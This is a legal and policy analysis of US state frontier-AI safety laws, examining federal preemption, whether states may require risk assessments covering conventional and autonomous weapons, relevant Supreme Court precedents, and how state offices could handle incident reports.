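Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the current session ends, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Smith (2026) writes in the Lawfare article *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats are set to control both chambers from January. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to remain in place after the elections, but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

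This makes sweeping preemption with nothing in return less likely, though not impossible, since Trahan's June draft shows that some Democrats will trade state powers for federal ones. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto anything too friendly to the states. In its March 2026 framework for legislation, his administration argued that states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but could keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Any law that passes will probably combine stronger federal duties with some preemption, roughly as the FRONTIER Act does now.

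State legislators therefore have some time, but they can't know how much. If "new" in section 9 means new since the federal act, an amendment passed in 2027 might be protected while the same amendment passed in 2028 might be void.

### Would a longer list make preemption more likely?

Because the three laws use matching definitions, a developer can write one risk assessment for all of them, so the laws act as a national standard. Opponents of changing the definition argue that if one state adds bombs and another adds "other grave harms", companies will have a stronger complaint to take to Congress, and states could lose their existing laws for a small improvement.

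The complaint is popular in Washington. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan warn against making innovators deal with "dozens of different legal regimes". *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says their July bill would prevent a patchwork. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope can look small but have often held up legislation.

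But the states' definitions already matched when Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June. Matching definitions did not protect the states then, and they would not satisfy a White House that objects in principle to state regulation of AI development. The laws also already differ in ways that cost companies more than an extra item in a definition would, such as incident-reporting deadlines and Illinois's yearly audit.

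The audit requirement is the best evidence for the opposite argument, that a state which goes further can raise the federal standard. Bullock quotes the Illinois requirement that auditors have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" and follow generally accepted standards and best practices. The FRONTIER Act, dated 16 days after Illinois's governor signed that law, would require a yearly compliance audit for large developers nationwide, and it uses the same phrase about competence and much the same language about methods. Its drafters probably copied Illinois, though both texts may draw on an earlier source. Bullock also finds that parts of the June draft's transparency rules came almost word for word from California's SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is plainly a version of California's.

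If Congress tends to start from the states' text, adding conventional weapons to a state law now gives them a fair chance of ending up in the federal definition. Congress could delete them, but someone would have to propose that, and a phrase in an existing law has defenders and some record of how companies handle it.

Illinois would lose some of its own authority despite its influence, because section 9 would bar further state audit rules and perhaps displace the one it has. Something similar happened to Vermont, which in July 2016 became the first state to enforce a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food. Later that month, Congress replaced the law with a national disclosure rule. The federal rule was weaker, since companies could use a scannable code instead of words on the packet, but it applied in all fifty states. Whether this was a good result for Vermont's legislators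 depends on whether they cared more about keeping their own law or about extending disclosure to the rest of the country.

Differences between state laws don't always lead Congress to act, though. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. By 2018 every other state had one too, with different definitions of personal information and different deadlines. Companies complained about the patchwork throughout, but Congress never agreed on a general law to replace it.

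A developer can publish one AI risk report that covers the longest state list of harms. That makes the report more like a breach notice than a food label, since a manufacturer can't easily print separate packets for Vermont. Congress would have little practical reason to step in if one state simply named conventional weapons, but it would have more reason if three states passed catch-all clauses with different wording.

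States can also reduce the risk by moving together. Connecticut wrote its food-labelling law to take effect only once several other states had passed similar ones. California could likewise pass a law that adds conventional weapons to its list only once New York or Illinois does. This would keep the definitions aligned, but California would give up the influence that comes from going first, and the change might never take effect.

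### Complying through a federal standard

SB 53 already has a way to limit duplicate reporting if federal rules arrive. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to address catastrophic risk and whose rules on reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated federal standard, California will treat it as complying with the state's reporting rules for as long as it does so. A developer that then breaks the federal standard also breaks California's law.

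The clause covers only incident reports. It does not let a company use a federal document in place of its state framework or transparency report, so the clause would not reduce the cost of assessing extra risks.

The FRONTIER Act would probably qualify today, judging by the kinds of incident it covers. It goes further than SB 53 in places, because theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. If California named conventional weapons, the federal law would have a gap, because a developer could comply with it fully and never tell any government that its model had helped with the stadium bombing. The state office would have to decide whether the two laws were still substantially equivalent when the federal one omitted a rare but very serious kind of incident, and it could reasonably go either way. If it decided they were not, every developer would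 have to report every incident twice, including the thefts and cyberattacks that both laws cover.

The amendment could prevent this by requiring the office to compare the laws one type of incident at a time. Developers would then send most reports to the federal government and report to California only when a conventional weapon was involved. This would also work for a catch-all with the existing thresholds, because a company could count the casualties and check whether the federal list covered the cause. It would not help much with SB 1047's clause, because a closed federal list cannot match an open-ended state one, and a company unsure whether an incident was "of comparable severity" would also be unsure whether it had to report separately to California. The same would be true of any similar clause in New York or Illinois.

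## May states regulate AI risks that touch national defence?

Even if Congress never passes a law on frontier AI, the Constitution bars states from regulating some subjects, and defence is the clearest example. California could probably still require a developer to assess how much its model would help someone bomb a stadium, because states have always policed bombs and guns. A state would have a much weaker legal case for requiring an assessment of weapons that a contractor builds for the Pentagon or sells to an allied army. An amendment naming autonomous weapons would cover both situations without distinguishing between them, so it needs the most careful drafting.

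### What the war powers take away from states

Article I of the Constitution lets Congress declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for the armed forces. Article II makes the president commander in chief. Article I also bars states from keeping troops or warships in peacetime without Congress's consent, or from fighting a war unless invaded or in immediate danger. None of these clauses mentions private companies.

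The Supreme Court gave Congress's war powers their broadest recent reading in *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022). Le Roy Torres, a state trooper and army reservist, came home from Iraq with a lung disease, and Texas refused to move him to a job he could still do. A federal statute let him sue, but Texas claimed that he could not sue a state without its consent. A five-to-four majority ruled for Torres, reasoning that when the states joined the Union, they agreed that their sovereignty would yield to federal policy on building and keeping a military.

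A developer fighting an amendment would quote that reasoning, but it would not help much. In Torres, the Court enforced a statute that Congress had passed under its war powers, and no such statute requires AI companies to keep weapons risks secret. The idea that military powers are exclusively federal is also disputed. Before the ruling, the Volokh Conspiracy reported that Robert Leider, a law professor, thought it was false. The Constitution leaves the states a small military role, since they appoint the militia's officers and train it under Congress's rules.

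The Supreme Court's April 2026 decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* is more useful to the states. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for Fluor, a military contractor, set off a suicide vest at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, survived with a fractured skull and brain injuries. He sued Fluor under South Carolina law for failing to supervise the bomber. Fluor and the federal government argued that the structure of the Constitution bars such suits when they arise in a combat zone.

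Six justices disagreed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the federal war powers had never barred every lawsuit connected with a war. He added that states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as any private company unless a federal statute provides otherwise. As one example, he cited a Second World War case in which the court let a state apply its milk-price rules to a dairy that supplied soldiers on a military base.

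If a state's negligence law can apply to a contractor on a base in a war zone, the war powers alone seem unlikely to stop a state from asking a company in San Francisco for its test results. But Hencely sued over conduct the army had not authorised, so the ruling does not settle what happens when a state's rule conflicts with the military's wishes.

Three justices would have ruled for Fluor. In his *Hencely* dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the Constitution itself displaces any state law that substantially interferes with how the federal government conducts wars. He worried that lawyers would demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. A state lawsuit over a military AI product could raise the same problem, because the state's attorney general might need test records that the Pentagon wants to keep secret.

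### Federal immunity and the contractor defence

States may not regulate the federal government directly, so California could not order the army to publish a frontier AI framework. They also may not treat federal contractors worse than other companies. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for certain workers to claim compensation for illness or injury. The law applied only to people working for the United States at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, so it raised costs for the federal government but not for other employers.

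A state duty that applied only to models sold to the Pentagon would probably be invalid because it would single out federal contractors. The three frontier laws avoid this problem because they apply to every large developer, whoever its customers are.

Contractors also have their own defence, which the Supreme Court created in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed during training and its pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the federal contract required it to open outwards. A military supplier can use the defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers it knew about.

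The defence is narrow. In *Boyle* the court gave the example of a company that sells the government an air conditioner with a specified cooling capacity. If the contract doesn't mention safety features, the company can obey both the contract and a state law that requires a safety feature. The justices relied on the same example in *Hencely*, and noted that a supplier would generally have no defence if the government had bought a stock model.

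A frontier model that the Pentagon buys off the shelf is much more like the air conditioner in *Boyle* than the helicopter, because the developer can both deliver the model and assess its risks for California. State and federal duties would conflict if the contract required secrecy, for example by forbidding the company to reveal how well a customised model selects targets. SB 53 does not apply when it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, which leads to roughly the same result as *Boyle*. The New York and Illinois laws have no such clause, so a company there would have to persuade a court to extend *Boyle* from injury lawsuits to reporting duties.

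### Foreign affairs

The Constitution also gives foreign policy to the federal government, and that power has threatened state disclosure laws more than the war powers have. The closest precedent concerns life insurance. Many European insurers never paid out on policies they had sold to Jews before and during the Second World War. In 1999 California required every insurer doing business in the state to disclose all the policies that it or any related company had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, or lose its licence.

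President Bill Clinton had meanwhile negotiated a fund of 10 billion marks with Germany and backed a voluntary commission to settle insurance claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that California's law was preempted because it interfered with the president's foreign policy by using compulsion where he had chosen voluntary cooperation.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. According to a FindLaw commentary, she found the supposed conflict especially weak because the law only made companies disclose information. The majority disagreed, so a state can't assume that a law that only requires disclosure is safe from this kind of challenge.

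The frontier laws and California's insurance law cover different subjects. The insurance law dealt with wrongs committed in Europe decades earlier, about which the president had reached agreements with other governments. A report on whether a model helps people build truck bombs concerns the safety of the state's own residents, and no known agreement with another country covers it. The White House's voluntary programme for testing frontier models is a domestic policy, so any comparison a developer might draw with Clinton's voluntary commission is weak unless the programme becomes part of an agreement with a foreign government.

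Courts have sometimes struck down state laws for intruding on foreign affairs, even without a conflicting federal policy. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), residents of East Germany stood to inherit property from a relative in Oregon. Oregon would keep the property unless they proved, among other things, that their government would not confiscate it. Judges applying such laws had begun to pass judgement on communist countries. The Supreme Court held that Oregon was intruding on foreign affairs, even though the Justice Department had told the justices that it saw no undue interference in this case.

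Justia's *State Laws Affecting Foreign Relations* notes that this is still the only case in which the Supreme Court has struck down a state law on that ground. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) calls the doctrine "controversial and mostly moribund". The justices could now revive or limit it, because oil companies are using it against a climate lawsuit from local governments in Colorado. Bomboy (2026), in *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court’s next term*, reported that the case would open the court's October session. No ruling is known yet.

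The doctrine matters more in California than its national record suggests. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung AG* (2012), the Ninth Circuit used it to strike down a California law that let the families of Armenian genocide victims sue over insurance policies from as early as 1875. The court asked whether the law really addressed a traditional state responsibility, and whether it intruded on federal power over foreign affairs. The plaintiffs argued that the law regulated insurance, as states always have. The court looked instead at the law's "real purpose", and noted that it applied only to certain old policies and certain victims.

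A frontier AI law that named conventional weapons should pass that test, because it would apply to all large developers and aim to prevent killings at home. The legislature's opening findings could still cause it to fail. The United States has long resisted a treaty banning autonomous weapons. If the findings called for such a ban, or criticised a foreign army's use of AI, a judge could reasonably conclude that the state was taking a position on foreign policy.

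An amendment that names crimes instead of weapons would be hard to apply to a foreign army's air strikes. It would also raise a problem under *Zschernig*, because a dispute might require a California judge to rule on how an allied government fights its wars. A legislature that chose this wording should therefore exclude the acts of foreign armed forces.

### Arms-export law

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president control exports of items on the US Munitions List, usually by requiring a State Department licence. The controls cover both hardware and "technical data", which is information needed to design, build or operate the listed items. Giving such data to a foreign citizen counts as an export even if both people are in the same office in California.

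This limits what a state can make a developer publish. Suppose a developer tests its model and finds that it can design a missile guidance system. Posting the design online could be a federal crime, so no state could require it. But the three laws require summaries, and a company can report that the model produced a working design in seven of 20 attempts without revealing the designs. The laws also allow redactions for national security, which would cover most of the remaining sensitive details.

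Requiring reports on particular sales would be harder to defend. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Three months after the law passed, Congress had imposed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or lift them. The Court ruled against the state law because it weakened the president's bargaining position, even though some companies could have obeyed both sets of rules. The justices also treated formal protests from foreign governments as evidence of the harm.

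Congress has given the president similar discretion over arms exports. If a state made a company publish a risk assessment of a missile sale that the State Department had licensed, and the buyer's government complained to Washington, the company could make the same argument as the businesses in *Crosby*. The state might still win, because a disclosure law does not deliberately apply economic pressure as the Massachusetts law did. But the state would risk a difficult lawsuit for information that has little to do with protecting its residents.

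### What states already do about weapons

The states base their claim on the police power, their general authority to protect health, safety and public order. All three states control explosives and bombs, and New York and Illinois have had their own terrorism offences since the early 2000s. New York used its law against the gunman who killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, and he pleaded guilty in state court to domestic terrorism motivated by hate.

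States can also punish attacks on the federal government itself. After a federal jury acquitted Terry Nichols of murder for his part in the Oklahoma City bombing, Oklahoma tried him in state court, where a jury convicted him of 161 murders in 2004. If a state can prosecute someone for helping to bomb a federal building, it would be odd if the Constitution stopped it from asking an AI company whether its product could help someone carry out a similar attack.

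States regulate newer weapons too. In 2014 Wisconsin made it a felony to operate an armed drone. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give computer files for 3D-printing a gun to anyone in the state who is not a licensed or registered gun maker. The New Jersey law is a useful precedent because it restricts information that helps people make weapons, even though federal export rules cover some of the same files. It is also far stricter than a duty to assess and disclose.

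In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court protected the states' role even where a treaty was involved. After Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, learned that her husband had made her best friend pregnant, she repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty against chemical warfare, and the law's wording seemed to cover what she had done.

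All nine justices ruled for Bond. Six of them read the law narrowly, reasoning that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to turn an ordinary local assault into a federal chemical weapons crime. The ruling is about how to read federal statutes and gives states no new powers, but it suggests that courts won't treat every use of a weapon as a matter of national defence just because armies use something similar. Building a truck bomb with a model's help is much closer to Bond's crime than to an attack by a foreign army.

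### Why autonomous weapons are the hard case

A clause on autonomous weapons covers both attackers who ask a model to write targeting software for a few cheap drones and engineers who use the same model to build weapons for the Pentagon. The state has a strong claim to regulate the risk from the attackers but a weak one to regulate the engineers' work, even though the software might be almost identical.

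Wisconsin dealt with this by exempting members of the armed forces and the National Guard acting in their official capacity. The three AI laws have a broader exclusion, for "lawful activity of the federal government", but it does not clearly cover everyone who makes or buys weapons lawfully.

| Who uses the model's help | Does the exclusion apply? | Main federal objection to a state duty |
|---|---|---|
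| US forces in a military operation | Yes, if the operation is lawful | States may not regulate federal operations |
| A contractor designing a weapon for the Pentagon | Unclear | The duty may contradict the contract |
| An allied army that buys through the US government | Perhaps to the sale, but not to the army's use of the weapon | Interference with foreign policy |
| An allied army that buys directly from a licensed company | No | Interference with foreign policy and arms-export law |
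| A civilian attacker in the United States | No | None of much weight |

There are arguments for and against applying the exclusion to contractors. In *Hencely*, Thomas quoted an older ruling that companies supplying the government "do not perform governmental functions", which suggests that a contractor's design work is not federal activity. A contractor could answer that any deaths would come from the army's use of the weapon, which is federal activity. If that is right, a company that sold only to the Pentagon would have little to assess except accidents, theft and resale.

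The word "lawful" also means that if experts disagreed about whether a military strike was legal, a state court might have to settle the question to decide whether the exclusion applied. Even the majority in *Hencely* might object, because the judge would be reviewing the military's own decision. A legislature could avoid this problem for the armed forces by excluding all their official operations.

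An exclusion for licensed arms makers should apply to work done under a federal defence contract or an export licence, not to the whole company. Otherwise a developer with one small Pentagon contract might claim that its public chatbot is exempt.

The Trump administration is unlikely to accept state conditions on how the military uses AI, since it would not accept them from a supplier. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The dispute was over contract terms and did not involve any state law.

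A disclosure duty could end up enforcing a company's own conditions on military use, even though it sets none itself. A large developer must comply with its published framework. If autonomous weapons were on the list of catastrophic risks, a developer might promise in its framework never to supply a model for them. If it later yielded to Pentagon pressure and supplied one, the state attorney general could sue it for breaking the promise. The company could avoid this by changing its framework first, and in California the clause on federal contracts might protect it. New York and Illinois should add a similar clause if they list autonomous weapons as a catastrophic risk.

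### Whether state offices could handle the reports

State officials know more about bombs and guns than about most of the dangers already on the list. Police forces across the country have bomb squads with FBI-trained technicians, and state crime laboratories examine firearms every day. An official who received a summary of a bomb-planning test could find someone nearby who understood it, which is less likely with a summary about engineered viruses.

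However, some of the offices that receive the reports are better placed to handle them than others. Illinois's emergency management agency is also the state's homeland security office and has its own nuclear safety staff. California's Office of Emergency Services helps run the state's threat assessment centre, where officials share intelligence about terrorism. New York's AI office is in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has experience with cybersecurity rules but would have to ask the state police or another agency about explosives. None of the three offices has an obvious source of expertise on autonomous targeting software. Most of that expertise is in the armed forces and their contractors.

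Classified findings should be rare. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company's tests of its own model would not normally qualify. They might qualify if a federal laboratory ran the test or supplied secret material for it. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because federal law can treat information about their design as secret even when a private person works it out. The state offices already face this problem because the current lists include nuclear weapons, and adding truck bombs would hardly make it worse.

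A company may send a classified finding only to state officials who have both a security clearance and a need to know. Under a federal programme created in 2010, some state officials hold clearances, usually at the "secret" level. Federal agencies decide who gets them, so a state can't give its AI office access by passing a law. Export-controlled findings are easier to share, because giving them to an American official in Sacramento is not an export. The office would still have to withhold them from most foreign citizens among its employees and outside consultants.

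Leaks are a further risk, since a collection of reports on how AI models help with attacks would be valuable to attackers. SB 53 exempts incident reports and the confidential summaries about internal use from California's public records law, and it lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government. But the redaction rule applies only to documents a developer publishes. An amendment could extend the rule to confidential filings. A developer could then leave out classified or export-controlled details, tell the state it had done so, and name the federal agency that holds the full version.
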